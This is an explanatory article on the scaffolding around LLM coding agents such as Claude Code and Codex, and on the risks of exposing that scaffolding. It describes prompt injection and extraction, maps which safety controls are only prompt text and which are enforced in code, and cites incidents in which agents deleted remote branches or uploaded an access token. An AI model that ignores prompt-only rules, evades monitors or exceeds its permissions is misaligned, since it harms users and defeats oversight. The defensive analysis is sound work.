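# The Scaffolding of Autonomous Language Model Agents and the Security Risks of Disclosing It

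## What agent scaffolding is and the ways it can become known

An agent scaffold is the software around a large language model that turns it into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on files, programs or websites. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which write and repair software from a computer's command line. The scaffold holds an agent's standing instructions, its tools and many of its safety controls. Outsiders can learn about these in several ways, only some of which the maker intends. How much this harms the maker depends on what the scaffold contains.

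### From a bare model to an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and no loop, according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug in a repository, the folder that holds a software project's code and its history. The model can guess at a fix, but it cannot open the faulty file, change it or run the tests, so the developer has to copy text back and forth by hand.

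Tools remove that chore. A tool is a function, such as one that reads a file or runs a command, that the scaffold describes to the model in text. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to run a named function. The scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. This cycle is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex CLI the cycle ends when the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the user. To fix the bug, the model might request a search for the failing function, then the file's contents, then an edit, then a test run. If a test failed, the model would request another edit.

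The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the history with each one. The history takes up room in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at one call, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so scaffolds shorten or summarise the history to fit a long task into the window, a process called compaction. A scaffold can also start a sub-agent, a second model session with its own prompt and tools, which works on part of the task and returns only its result. Each call begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold puts before the user's request.

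An agent with these parts could fix the bug, but it could also delete the repository. Permission rules and sandboxes guard against that. A permission rule in the scaffold's code allows an action, blocks it or makes the program ask the user. A sandbox uses the operating system or a container (an isolated environment for running programs) to limit what the agent's processes can read, write or reach. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code treats the two as separate layers. If a faulty permission rule lets a command through, any sandbox in place still limits what that command can do.

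*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) measured how much these additions help by testing one model, GPT-4 Turbo, on 300 real bug reports from Python projects. The model solved 2.67% of them when a search program gave it the likely files and it had to write its correction in one attempt. It solved 11% with a loop and an ordinary Linux command line, and 18% with commands designed for a language model. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, stayed the same throughout. Later models have scored far higher, but the comparison isolates the scaffold's contribution, which most published results do not.

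### The scaffold and its neighbours

"Harness" is a synonym for scaffold, and many companies prefer it. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, gives the broadest definition: all code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it by what it determines, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when it may stop. Hugging Face also records a distinction between the two terms, in which the scaffold is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and the harness is the program that runs the loop. The broad sense is more useful for security because instructions and code are often distributed together. For example, OpenAI bundles Codex's prompts into the program that users install.

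De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets a stricter test with four conditions: an adaptive loop, tools that can change something outside the model, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls meets the last condition, but a log entry does not because it has no effect on what happens. A loop with powerful tools and no such control is therefore not a harness under this test. Yet developers can build and run such loops, and security reviewers have more reason to examine them than to examine any others, so the last condition works better as a minimum standard than as part of the definition.

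Three neighbouring things share some of the vocabulary. A framework, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is a library that a developer imports in order to build an agent, whereas the scaffold is the program that then runs. The line is blurring, since LangChain now ships a scaffold of its own. Even so, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent systems, ten of them coding agents, and found no general-purpose framework in the running core of any. An evaluation harness wraps a finished agent, gives it test tasks and records the scores; the benchmark SWE-bench, from which Yang and colleagues took their bug reports, has one. An orchestrator of several agents hands out work to agents that each have their own scaffold. Omnigent, which the company Databricks released in June 2026, coordinates the scaffolds of eleven vendors in this way and has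 no editing loop itself. (De Macedo uses "orchestrator" for something else, a fixed sequence of steps that runs the same way whatever happens.)

### The seven subsystems

Barbaste and colleagues divide the scaffold into seven subsystems, though not every system they studied includes all seven.

1. The agent loop alternates calls to the model with the execution of actions, and governs when to stop and how to recover from failure.
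2. Model integration assembles the prompt, speaks the protocol of the model's provider and handles matters such as caching and the choice of model.
3. Tools and actions define and execute what the agent can do, above all the editing of files.
4. Memory and context management rations the context window and keeps knowledge from one turn or session to the next.
5. Safety and permissions determine which actions run, which need the user's approval and which the scaffold forbids, and isolate their execution.
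6. Orchestration starts and coordinates sub-agents and connects the agent to others.
7. Extensibility lets users and outside developers add abilities, for instance through plug-ins or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

The amount of code that implements this list varies enormously. Mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold, covers the seven points in roughly 100 lines. It has one tool, never shortens its history, coordinates no sub-agents and uses limits on cost and number of steps for control. Codex had grown to about 1.1 million lines by July 2026. In spring 2026 the makers of mini-SWE-agent reported a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a selected set of the benchmark's tasks, while the figure for Codex was 69.1%. The two ran with different models and at different dates, so the scores do not rank the scaffolds, but they do suggest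 that solving benchmark tasks takes very little scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in the large systems serves safety, user experience, extensibility and the various programs through which people reach the agent, so an outsider would mostly be reading that code if such a scaffold became known.

### A short history

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop in its present form. It prompted a language model to alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation of the result. In some of its tests, the only actions were three simple commands for consulting Wikipedia. In 2023 Auto-GPT, an open-source program, made the idea widely known by applying a similar loop to open-ended goals that a user stated in a sentence or two. SWE-agent followed in May 2024 and moved attention to the design of the tools. Long before these systems, software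 testers used the word "harness" for the scripts that run code under test, and machine-learning researchers used it for their evaluation programs. Its newer sense spread within weeks in early 2026. On 5 February, *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) gave the name "harness engineering" to the habit of answering each mistake an agent makes with a change to its instructions or tools that prevents a repeat. Six days later OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), and on 17 February a memo also titled *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026) described the term as two weeks old. The loop itself changed less than the vocabulary. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined thirteen open-source coding scaffolds and found that seven still used a ReAct loop as their main control structure.

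### Prompt injection and prompt extraction

The system prompt, user request, file contents and web pages all reach the model as text in the same context window. Codex labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but the label does not guarantee that the model will treat the message accordingly. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a file, a web page or a tool result. For example, a document in the repository might contain an instruction to send the developer's passwords to a stranger.

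Prompt extraction means getting a deployed agent to reveal, through ordinary interaction, prompts, tools or structure that its provider has kept hidden. It differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker gets their own text into the agent's input, usually to cause an action that harms the user. If an injection succeeds, a permission rule or a sandbox can still stop the harmful command. These defences do little against extraction, because an agent needs no special permission to write its own instructions into a reply. An attacker can also combine the two by injecting text that asks for the system prompt.

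### Client side and server side

How much outsiders can learn about a scaffold without asking the agent depends on where each part runs. Users can inspect the client-side parts, which run on their own machines, but not the server-side parts, which run on the provider's.

Most products mix the two. In Codex, Bolin writes, the program on the user's machine supplies the instructions and the tool definitions, while OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message and the order in which all three enter the prompt. The server also performs compaction, and its output includes an encrypted item that the client later passes back but cannot read. So even a scaffold whose source code anyone can download has parts that nobody outside the company sees. Claude Code is divided similarly. In its auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions in place of the user, a server-side probe scans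 tool results for suspicious content. Anthropic can also run whole sessions on its own infrastructure, but this hides less than it may seem to, because those sessions share an engine with the program that users install.

If a builder runs a control on the server, people who take the installed program apart can't read the control's code. Outsiders can still observe what the control lets through.

### Five routes of exposure

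Exposure is any way in which outsiders come to know a scaffold. Deliberate exposure is disclosure, and accidental exposure is a leak. There are five main routes:

1. Open release: the provider publishes the scaffold's source code, as OpenAI does with Codex CLI.
2. Published prompts: the provider makes the agent's instructions public, either on their own or, as with Codex, as files alongside the code.
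3. Inspection of the installed program or its traffic: a user reads the files on their own disk, or logs the requests that the program sends to the model.
4. Questioning the agent: someone obtains the prompts or tool descriptions through prompt extraction.
5. Accidental leak: the provider lets out material it meant to keep, for instance by leaving in a release a source map, a debugging file that links compressed program code to the original readable source and may contain that source.

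Inspection and questioning can reveal some of a company's scaffolding even if the company publishes nothing and leaks nothing by mistake. Each route gives incomplete information, and the gaps differ. Logged traffic, for example, contains the reminders that Claude Code inserts into a conversation, according to Anthropic's glossary, but not text that a server adds after the request arrives.

Exposure is also hard to reverse. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open and announced a closed successor, Antigravity CLI, in May 2026, but anyone with a copy of the last open version can still read it. Claude Code's source code was exposed in March 2026 without Anthropic's consent, and a copy has circulated since. Rombaut left Claude Code out of the April 2026 study because Anthropic had not published the source code, but Barbaste and colleagues, writing in July, could analyse it from the circulating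 copy.

A leaked scaffold does not include the model. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the client only sends requests to them. Reproducing the model's abilities would require another method, such as distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, including records of its tool use. Distillation requires access to the running model or to stored outputs, and the scaffold's code provides neither. The leak also does not include training data, because the scaffold does not need it to run. Customer data is normally stored elsewhere. Claude Code, for instance, saves each session's transcript on the user's own machine by default. However, if a provider has packaged real logs, test records or working passwords with its code, the leak is also a data breach.

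## Following one task through the scaffold

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to stop a program from crashing when a date field is empty. The developer also says that the date-reading function must keep its current arguments, because another team's code calls it. Seven calls to the model might be enough to produce the patch.

### From the request to the patch

Before the first call, the scaffold assembles the prompt. The system prompt comes first, then any notes that the project's developers have left for agents (usually in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md), then the request. Descriptions of the available tools go along with every call. The rest of the work happens in a loop of about fifteen lines:

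```
messages = [system_prompt, project_notes, request]
steps, cost = 0, 0
while True:
    if steps >= MAX_STEPS or cost >= MAX_COST:
        return "stopped: limit reached"
    if count_tokens(messages) > COMPACT_AT:
        messages = compact(messages)
    reply = model(messages, tools)
    messages.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        return reply.text
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
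        result = run(call) if allowed(call) else "refused"
        messages.append(result)
    steps, cost = steps + 1, cost + reply.cost
```

The first reply contains a tool call that searches the repository for the date function. The scaffold checks the call against its permission rules, runs the search and appends the output. The second reply requests the text of the file that the search found, and the third replaces one line in it. After each of these steps the message list looks like this:

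```
Step 1: [system prompt, project notes, request,
         search call, search result]
Step 2: [system prompt, project notes, request,
         search call, search result, read call, file text]
Step 3: [system prompt, project notes, request,
         search call, search result, read call, file text,
         edit call, edit result]
```

In the fourth step, the agent runs the tests and one fails. The agent corrects the edit in the fifth step, and all tests pass in the sixth. The seventh reply is a message to the developer with no tool call, so the loop ends.

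That stop condition lets the model determine when the task ends, and it may stop too early. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, guards against this. If the model has changed code files and gives a final answer without fresh evidence that the change works, the scaffold sends it back to verify. The limits at the top of the loop guard against a model that never stops.

### What the history costs

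Each call resends the whole list. If the fixed prompt, including the tool descriptions, is 8,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, then call *n* carries 8,000 + 2,000 × (*n* − 1) tokens, and the 40th carries 86,000. Over all 40 calls, the fixed prompt accounts for 40 × 8,000 = 320,000 tokens and the history for 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 1,560,000, for a total of 1.88 million. Only 86,000 of those tokens are distinct text. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a task of 20 calls would need 540,000 tokens, less than a third as many.

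Prompt caching removes most of this expense. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of one request and reuses it when the next request starts with exactly the same tokens. OpenAI does this automatically for requests of at least 1,024 tokens, and *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) reports input savings of up to 90%. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 40 calls cost as much as 265,400 full-price tokens, or 14% of the uncached bill. InfoQ (2026), reporting on Bolin's article, describes the effect as a change from quadratic to linear inference, although the bill still has a quadratic part, at a tenth of its former size.

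Because the match has to be exact, caching determines much of how scaffolds assemble prompts. They put material that stays the same before material that changes. Claude Code builds its system prompt from a dozen or more named sections, with identity, general rules and tone before a marked boundary and the current environment and memory after it. OpenHands, an open-source agent that works with many providers' models, divides its prompt the same way. Hermes includes the date in its prompt but leaves out the time of day because it would make every new prompt different.

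Small mistakes here are expensive, and they are easy to overlook because the agent still gives correct answers. InfoQ reports that Codex's first version of MCP support listed the tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. In a log, such misses appear as a cached-token count that drops towards zero while the prompt keeps growing. Pi, an open-source agent with a deliberately small core, calculates at every turn the money lost to them.

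The prompts vary more than the order of their parts. Pi's system prompt is 30 or 40 lines long and leaves nearly all policy to the user's files. OpenCode, another open-source agent, keeps nine base prompts for different families of models. Codex gets its prompts from a catalogue on OpenAI's server, with a bundled copy as a fallback, so OpenAI can change the agent's instructions without releasing a new program. An outsider who studies an old copy of the client may be reading instructions that are no longer in use.

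### Five ways to arrange the work

The loop above is the simplest of several arrangements. Rombaut compared thirteen scaffolds along twelve dimensions in three layers: control, the interface to tools and files, and the management of resources such as context. He found five basic control patterns, which he calls loop primitives.

| Primitive | How it would handle the date bug | In its favour | Its price |
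|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model picks each action after seeing the last result | Adapts to surprises and needs little code | An early wrong turn affects every later step |
| Generate, test, repair | The scaffold runs checks after each edit and returns any errors | The model gets feedback without having to request it | Depends on the quality of the tests |
| Plan, then execute | The model writes a plan before it edits anything | The developer can correct a misunderstanding cheaply | The plan may rest on facts that only a test run would reveal |
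| Multiple attempts | The scaffold runs the task several times and selects a result | Separate attempts can avoid each other's mistakes | Every attempt costs money, and something has to judge them |
| Tree search | The scaffold tries alternative actions from the same point | The agent can abandon a bad branch | The scaffold has to restore the files for each branch |

Eleven of the thirteen scaffolds combine two or more of these patterns. SWE-agent can run several complete ReAct attempts and have a reviewing model choose the best. Aider checks each edit with tests and a linter (a program that finds likely errors in code), and by default lets the model try up to three times to fix any problems they find. Mini-SWE-agent and Agentless come closest to single-pattern designs. Mini-SWE-agent has only the ReAct loop. Agentless has no agent loop and follows a fixed sequence of stages, in which it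 narrows down the location of the bug, generates many patches independently and takes a majority vote.

If a scaffold uses tree search to control the agent, other parts of the scaffold must restore earlier states. DARS-Agent, a research scaffold, does this by resetting its container and repeating every command up to the chosen point. Branching at step 30 therefore requires repeating 30 commands before the agent can try something new. Moatless Tools, which uses a search method familiar from game-playing programs, avoids this repetition by keeping file changes in memory.

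Rombaut considers the question of who chooses the next action more fundamental than the shape of the loop. In Aider the user selects the files, so a search in the wrong part of the repository is the user's mistake. Agentless and AutoCodeRover fix the order of the stages in code. Nine of the thirteen let the model choose its actions, so it has to find the bug as well as fix it. Earlier research that Rombaut cites found that locating the bug was the main bottleneck, which is a reason to help the model with that step. His own study can't settle the matter, because he read the code and ran no performance tests.

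### One shell tool or dozens of typed tools

The thirteen scaffolds range from 0 tools in Aider, where the model writes its edits as formatted text, to 37 in Moatless Tools, which typically uses about 15 in a session. What the agents can do varies much less. Every scaffold that lets the model choose its actions supports reading, searching, editing and running code, even mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell tool.

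A single shell tool needs almost no description, and the model can combine existing commands in ways that no tool designer planned for. But the scaffold receives each call only as a string of shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict. A typed tool has a name and defined arguments, so the scaffold can validate a call, display it clearly and apply a precise permission rule. The scaffold can also run harmless calls in parallel. Each of Claude Code's 43 tools is marked as safe or unsafe to run alongside others, and the default is unsafe.

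Barbaste and colleagues recommend starting with the shell and adding a tool only when the agent's failures show a need for one. If long files overflow the shell's output, for example, the builder would add a tool for reading files. This is sensible advice for a builder who is still learning what the agent gets wrong. A product that asks users to approve actions may benefit from typed tools from the start, because a person can judge a proposed edit to one file faster than a long shell command.

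Tool designers have given editing the most attention. Several scaffolds have settled on exact replacement, in which the model supplies the old text and the new text, and the edit fails unless the old text occurs exactly once. Models handle this more reliably than line numbers, which shift with every edit, but a stray space can make the edit fail. OpenCode therefore tries nine progressively looser ways of matching, and Gemini CLI has a model repair the failed request. Looser matching lets more edits succeed but raises the risk of changing the wrong passage. Barbaste and colleagues suggest exact matching for the strongest models and looser matching for weaker ones.

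Two flaws in how scaffolds handle tools are hard to see from the outside. The first occurs when a model's reply hits its length limit in the middle of a tool call. The arguments can still look valid even though half the new text is missing, so Pi rejects every call in a reply that was cut off. The second is a tool description that doesn't match the code. According to its description, OpenCode's edit tool will fail if the model hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. Anyone who audits a scaffold from its prompts alone would wrongly conclude that it enforces such a rule.

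The coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied find code with text search, file-name patterns and, in some cases, programs that parse the code's structure. None of the eleven systems in the study searches source code with embeddings, which are numerical representations that let a program look for passages with similar meaning. This is probably because code changes too fast for a prepared index to stay current and developers' machines already have good text search. Embedding search does exist in research scaffolds such as Moatless Tools, which offers it to the model as a tool.

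A long list of tools also takes up space in every prompt. Deferred loading reduces this by leaving out most descriptions at first and giving the model a tool that searches for the rest. Barbaste and colleagues report that it makes Claude Code's initial prompt about 40% smaller, and they recommend it for scaffolds with more than about 15 tools. In the example, this would cut the fixed prompt from 8,000 tokens to 4,800 and save 128,000 tokens over 40 calls, only 7% of the total. The gain is larger when users connect many outside tools. Hermes switches to deferred loading when descriptions from MCP servers and plug-ins would fill more than 10% of the context window. In a 200,000-token window, that threshold is 20,000 tokens, more than twice the whole fixed prompt in the example. However, the model may never search for a tool it does not know about, in which case the log contains a clumsy series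 of shell commands instead of a single tool call.

### Making a long history fit

At 2,000 tokens per step, even a window of a million tokens fills up after about 500 steps, and sooner if a test run prints a long report. Rombaut found seven ways of dealing with this:

1. Do nothing. Mini-SWE-agent crashes when the history no longer fits.
2. Cut by rule. SWE-agent can keep the first and the most recent tool results and drop those in between.
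3. Limit growth by design. Prometheus, a research scaffold, gives each stage its own message list and clears it before a retry.
4. Select within a budget. Moatless Tools adds messages from the newest backwards until it reaches a set number of tokens.
5. Summarise at a threshold. Codex, Aider and others have a model summarise the older history.
6. Summarise and check. Gemini CLI adds a call in which the model looks for information that the summary has lost.
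7. Let the model choose. Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, gives the model a tool for requesting a summary.

Products now usually summarize the history once it reaches a set threshold. Barbaste and colleagues found this approach in seven of the eleven systems they studied, though the timing varied widely. Gemini CLI summarizes when the history reaches half the model's context limit and keeps the latest 30% word for word. Claude Code waits until about 13,000 tokens remain. Summarizing early discards detail that might still have fit, while summarizing late leaves little room for an unexpectedly large result. Several scaffolds therefore also run the same routine after an overflow.

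Compaction saves less money than the raw token count suggests. Suppose the scaffold in the example shortens the history to 20,000 tokens, including the fixed prompt, whenever the next call would exceed 50,000. This happens twice in 40 calls, and the total falls from 1.88 million tokens to about 1.34 million, including the input for the two summaries. But if cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the cost falls only from the equivalent of 265,400 tokens to about 233,000, because each compaction replaces text that the provider had already cached. SWE-agent has a setting that addresses the same problem by dropping old results in batches, so that the start of the prompt stays the same for several calls. The better reasons for compaction are that the task has to fit in the context window and that models tend to make worse use of a very full one.

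A summary can leave out something important. In the date example, the developer's condition about the function's arguments appears only in the request. A summary might record the crash, the edited file and the failing test but omit the condition. The model could then add an argument to the function, see all the tests pass and report success. Nothing in the log would look like an error. To catch this, a reviewer would have to find the compaction record, compare the text before and after it, and notice that a later edit breaks the omitted condition.

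Scaffolds guard against this in different ways. Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary, and Hermes protects the first three messages from compaction. OpenCode and Pi have the model update the previous summary instead of writing a new one, which helps early decisions survive repeated compaction. Keeping the user's own words is the most direct way to protect a constraint like the developer's, and requests are usually short enough to take up little context. Both studies examined code rather than completed tasks, so they don't show how often constraints get lost in practice.

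It also helps to keep the original history outside the prompt. Hermes closes the old session at each compaction and starts a new one linked to it, so the full record remains searchable. OpenHands stores every event permanently and shortens only the version it sends to the model. If an agent overwrites its history, as Aider does, a reviewer may not be able to tell what information the model had when it made a mistake.

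Some information is kept after the session ends. Codex has a background agent that extracts lessons from recent sessions and adds them to later prompts. Gemini CLI places proposed additions in an inbox, where the user can accept or reject them. This review takes time, but without it a mistaken lesson from one bug fix can affect other tasks a month later.

### Giving part of the task to a sub-agent

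A sub-agent keeps the details of its work out of the main history. Suppose 15 of the 40 calls in the example only explore the repository. If a sub-agent makes those 15 calls with its own 8,000-token prompt and returns a 2,000-token report, it uses 330,000 tokens. The main agent then needs 26 calls and 858,000 tokens. Together they use 1.19 million tokens instead of 1.88 million, and the largest call carries 58,000 tokens instead of 86,000. Caching reduces the saving from 37% to just under 25%.

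However, Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. This shows how fast token use rises when many agents explore at once. It does not show that delegation is wasteful in itself, because, as Barbaste and colleagues point out, the comparison is with a simple chat rather than a well-built single agent doing the same work. Anthropic also cautioned that most coding tasks offer fewer opportunities for parallel work than research does. Barbaste and colleagues advise builders to stay with one agent until they can identify a phase of broad exploration that would clearly benefit from using more.

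Nine of the eleven systems can nevertheless run sub-agents, and they differ most in how much context they give a sub-agent. Codex can pass on the full conversation or only the most recent turns, and it removes intermediate tool calls either way. Claude Code can give a sub-agent an exact copy of the main agent's system prompt so the two can share a cache. In Hermes, a sub-agent starts with no history, receives a stated goal and returns a summary.

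Starting a sub-agent with a fresh context takes little compute, but it can lose the developer's condition, just as compaction can. If the main agent delegates the fix without mentioning the condition about the function's arguments, the sub-agent never receives it. The main log will contain only the instruction and the final report, so an investigator has to continue in the sub-agent's own log. A scaffold should therefore record which session started which, as Codex does.

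### The same steps in small and large scaffolds

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of three scaffolds, which carry out these steps differently. Pi has about a tenth as much code as Codex.

| Step | Mini-SWE-agent (about 100 lines) | Pi (about 100,000 lines) | Codex (about 1.1 million lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One template, filled in at the start | Short text that changes with the active tools | Separate prompts for each model, sent by the server |
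| Tools | Shell only | Seven, of which four are active by default | 25 to 30, with search for deferred ones |
| Several calls in one reply | One after another | In parallel, with edits to the same file in sequence | In parallel, with results kept in order |
| Full context window | Crash | Summary that builds on the last one | Summary made locally or on the server |
| Sub-agents | None | Optional extension | Built in, including one per row of a table |
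| Limits | Steps, cost, time and malformed replies | None | Token budget for each session |

A scaffold's size is a poor guide to its controls. The smallest of the three has the most explicit limits on a runaway task, and Pi's developers left them out on purpose. Someone judging a scaffold has to check each step separately.

### Repeated actions and runaway cost

An agent that is stuck usually repeats itself, for example by running the same failing test again and again or switching back and forth between two edits. Studies that Rombaut reviews found such cycles in failed runs, and in one comparison the failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than the successful ones. A series of identical calls with identical results is much better evidence that an agent is stuck than the length of the run, which proves little alone because harder tasks take more steps and also fail more often.

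Scaffolds that look for this pattern respond in different ways. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, and after 30 turns it also has a model check whether the agent is making progress. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three identical calls. Hermes warns the model after two identical failures and can halt after eight, but the halt is off by default. Claude Code and Codex have no automatic detector. Checking for exact matches takes little compute, but it misses a repeated command if a single character changes. OpenHands looks for five patterns, including alternation between two actions.

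A limit on steps or spending stops runs that the detectors miss. If the example task ran for 400 calls instead of 40, it would use about 163 million tokens, 87 times as many. In the log, input tokens per call climb steadily while the files stop changing. Since later steps cost more than earlier ones, a spending limit controls the bill more directly than a step limit. Gemini CLI allows 100 turns by default. Hermes allows 90, then gives the model one last call to summarise its work. OpenCode has no limit unless the user sets one.

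None of these measures detects an agent that keeps making progress on top of its own mistakes. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents develop software through a series of dependent tasks, each starting from the code the agent had already written. Models that scored above 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38.03% here, a score set by Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but broke existing functions faster than they repaired them. Every step in the log of such a run can look normal, with new actions, moderate cost and a plausible final message. The warning sign is a test that passed after an earlier task and fails after a later one, which a scaffold can record only if it reruns the old tests.

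## Finding which safety controls depend on the scaffold

In the loop that fixed the date bug, a single expression, `allowed(call)`, checked the model's requests before they could affect the developer's files. A real product uses several controls in different places. Some are only text that the model reads, while others are code on the user's machine, a second model on the provider's server, or limits in the operating system. Swapping the model, editing a prompt or leaking the client's source code affects each of these differently, so a security review starts by finding where each control takes effect.

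### Listing the controls

Six steps produce a usable list:

1. Write down the actions that could do harm, such as deleting files, sending data elsewhere, spending money or changing a shared system.
2. Beside each action, write down everything meant to prevent it.
3. For each control, ask what would stop the action if the model ignored its instructions. If the answer is nothing, the control consists of training or prompt text.
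4. Note who can switch the control off, and in which modes it applies.
5. Note which tools, sub-agents and operating systems it covers.
6. Try a harmless version of the action and check that the control stops it.

| Where the control takes effect | Example | What happens if the model tries the action anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | A learned reluctance to delete files without asking | Nothing stops it |
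| Prompt text | "Do not push to the shared repository" in CLAUDE.md | Nothing stops it |
| Permission rule in client code | A deny rule for the push command | The scaffold refuses the call |
| Classifier on the server | A second model that reviews each risky call | The scaffold usually refuses the call, with a measurable error rate |
| Operating system | A sandbox without network access | The command starts but cannot connect |

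Controls are easy to put in the wrong row. The description of OpenCode's edit tool mentions a check that the tool's code never makes, so that check belongs under prompt text. OpenHands is a mixed case. One of its security analysers uses a risk rating that the system prompt tells the agent to give each of its actions. Code then determines whether that rating requires the user's confirmation. The code is a real control, but its input comes from the model it is supposed to restrain. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands can combine this analyser with others that match fixed patterns. It then acts on the most severe verdict, and if an analyser fails, it treats the action as high risk.

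A control can also exist but be switched off. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), an independent reference checked against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, lists six permission modes. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network requests. In Bypass Permissions mode, it skips the ordinary prompts, and Soldani considers this acceptable only in isolated containers or virtual machines. If a parent agent runs in Bypass Permissions mode, its sub-agents do too, even if their own definitions set a different mode. Organisations can fix the permission mode in managed settings, which users cannot override, so the list should record the mode and the settings level for every control.

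### A preference, a control and a boundary

Suppose the developer doesn't want the agent to push its fix to the team's shared repository. The simplest measure is to say so in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code delivers to the model as a user message after the system prompt. The model tries to follow the instruction but isn't guaranteed to, especially if it is vague or conflicts with another. Soldani therefore calls instructions in project files preferences. They work often enough that people mistake them for rules, which Soldani considers the most persistent confusion in current practice.

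A deny rule for the push command is a control because the scaffold compares each call with the rule before running anything, and the model's arguments for the push cannot change the result. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require it to ask the user, then allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud but allows one harmless command among them, Claude Code still blocks that command. Denying a whole tool by name also removes the tool from the model's context, so the model has no indication that the tool exists.

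A permission rule has to recognise a dangerous call from its text, and the code that does this can have bugs, such as the flaw in Claude Code's deny rules that became known in April 2026. A sandbox is a boundary that works without interpreting the command. If the operating system gives the agent's processes no network access, a push fails however the command is written, even if it comes from a script that the command starts. A sandbox is also less selective than a rule, because the same setting stops the agent from downloading a library it needs for the tests.

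Soldani notes that Claude Code's sandbox wraps shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead. Local MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the scaffold runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool call) run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows. An entry that reads "sandbox: yes" is therefore incomplete unless it names the tools and platforms the sandbox covers.

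### Claude Code and Codex compared

Barbaste and colleagues describe three permission layers in Claude Code and four in Codex. Their account of Claude Code is based on source code from March 2026, and they note that the product had changed considerably by July, the date of their Codex source.

| Control | Claude Code, March 2026 | Codex, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and hooks | Hooks can block a call before it runs | Written rules allow, forbid or prompt, and hooks can also block |
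| Review by a model | A classifier reviews the call | A separate session, called Guardian, reviews calls that would need approval |
| The user | A dialog asks about unresolved calls | Calls that the rules mark for approval |
| Operating system | Optional sandbox on Linux and macOS | Built-in sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows |

Some details of the Codex design are useful to anyone building a scaffold. A rule file can include examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and Codex tests them when it loads the file, so a badly written rule fails early. If Guardian takes too long or returns a malformed answer, Codex treats the result as a refusal. On Linux, the sandbox makes the file system read-only except for chosen folders. Within those folders, it still protects the project's version history and the agent's configuration, so the agent cannot loosen its own rules by editing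 them.

Background sub-agents in Claude Code cannot show the user a dialog, so the scaffold denies any call that would need the user's answer. This is a safe default, but it can make a task fail for reasons the user never sees on screen.

The two products now share most of this structure, and even the names of Codex's hook events are copied from Claude Code. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the remaining difference is that Codex relies on the operating system to guarantee safety, while Claude Code relies on layers of review. If a rule or verdict is wrong in Codex, the sandbox still provides a backstop. Claude Code has that backstop only if someone has turned the sandbox on, and Soldani's handbook shows that this was still a separate setting in November.

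Five of the eleven systems in the study have no sandbox of their own. Pi's developers omitted one on purpose, arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", so users who want isolation have to add it themselves. Hermes also leaves isolation to whatever container or remote machine the user chooses, but it blocks twelve patterns of catastrophic command, such as erasing a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off. Any scaffold with a mode that skips approval prompts could add this precaution with little effort.

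### How auto mode reviews actions

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. In incidents from the company's internal log, one agent deleted branches of a remote repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the model was trying to help but took more initiative than the user intended. Auto mode replaces most prompts with two automated checks, one on what the agent reads and one on what it does.

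The server-side probe scans tool results before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The suspect content still reaches the model, and the warning is only text, so the list of controls should put the detection under the server and the response under prompt text.

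The check on actions can refuse a call. It sorts calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching, run without review, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
2. Edits inside the project also run without review, since the developer can inspect and undo them through version control.
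3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and the starting of sub-agents.

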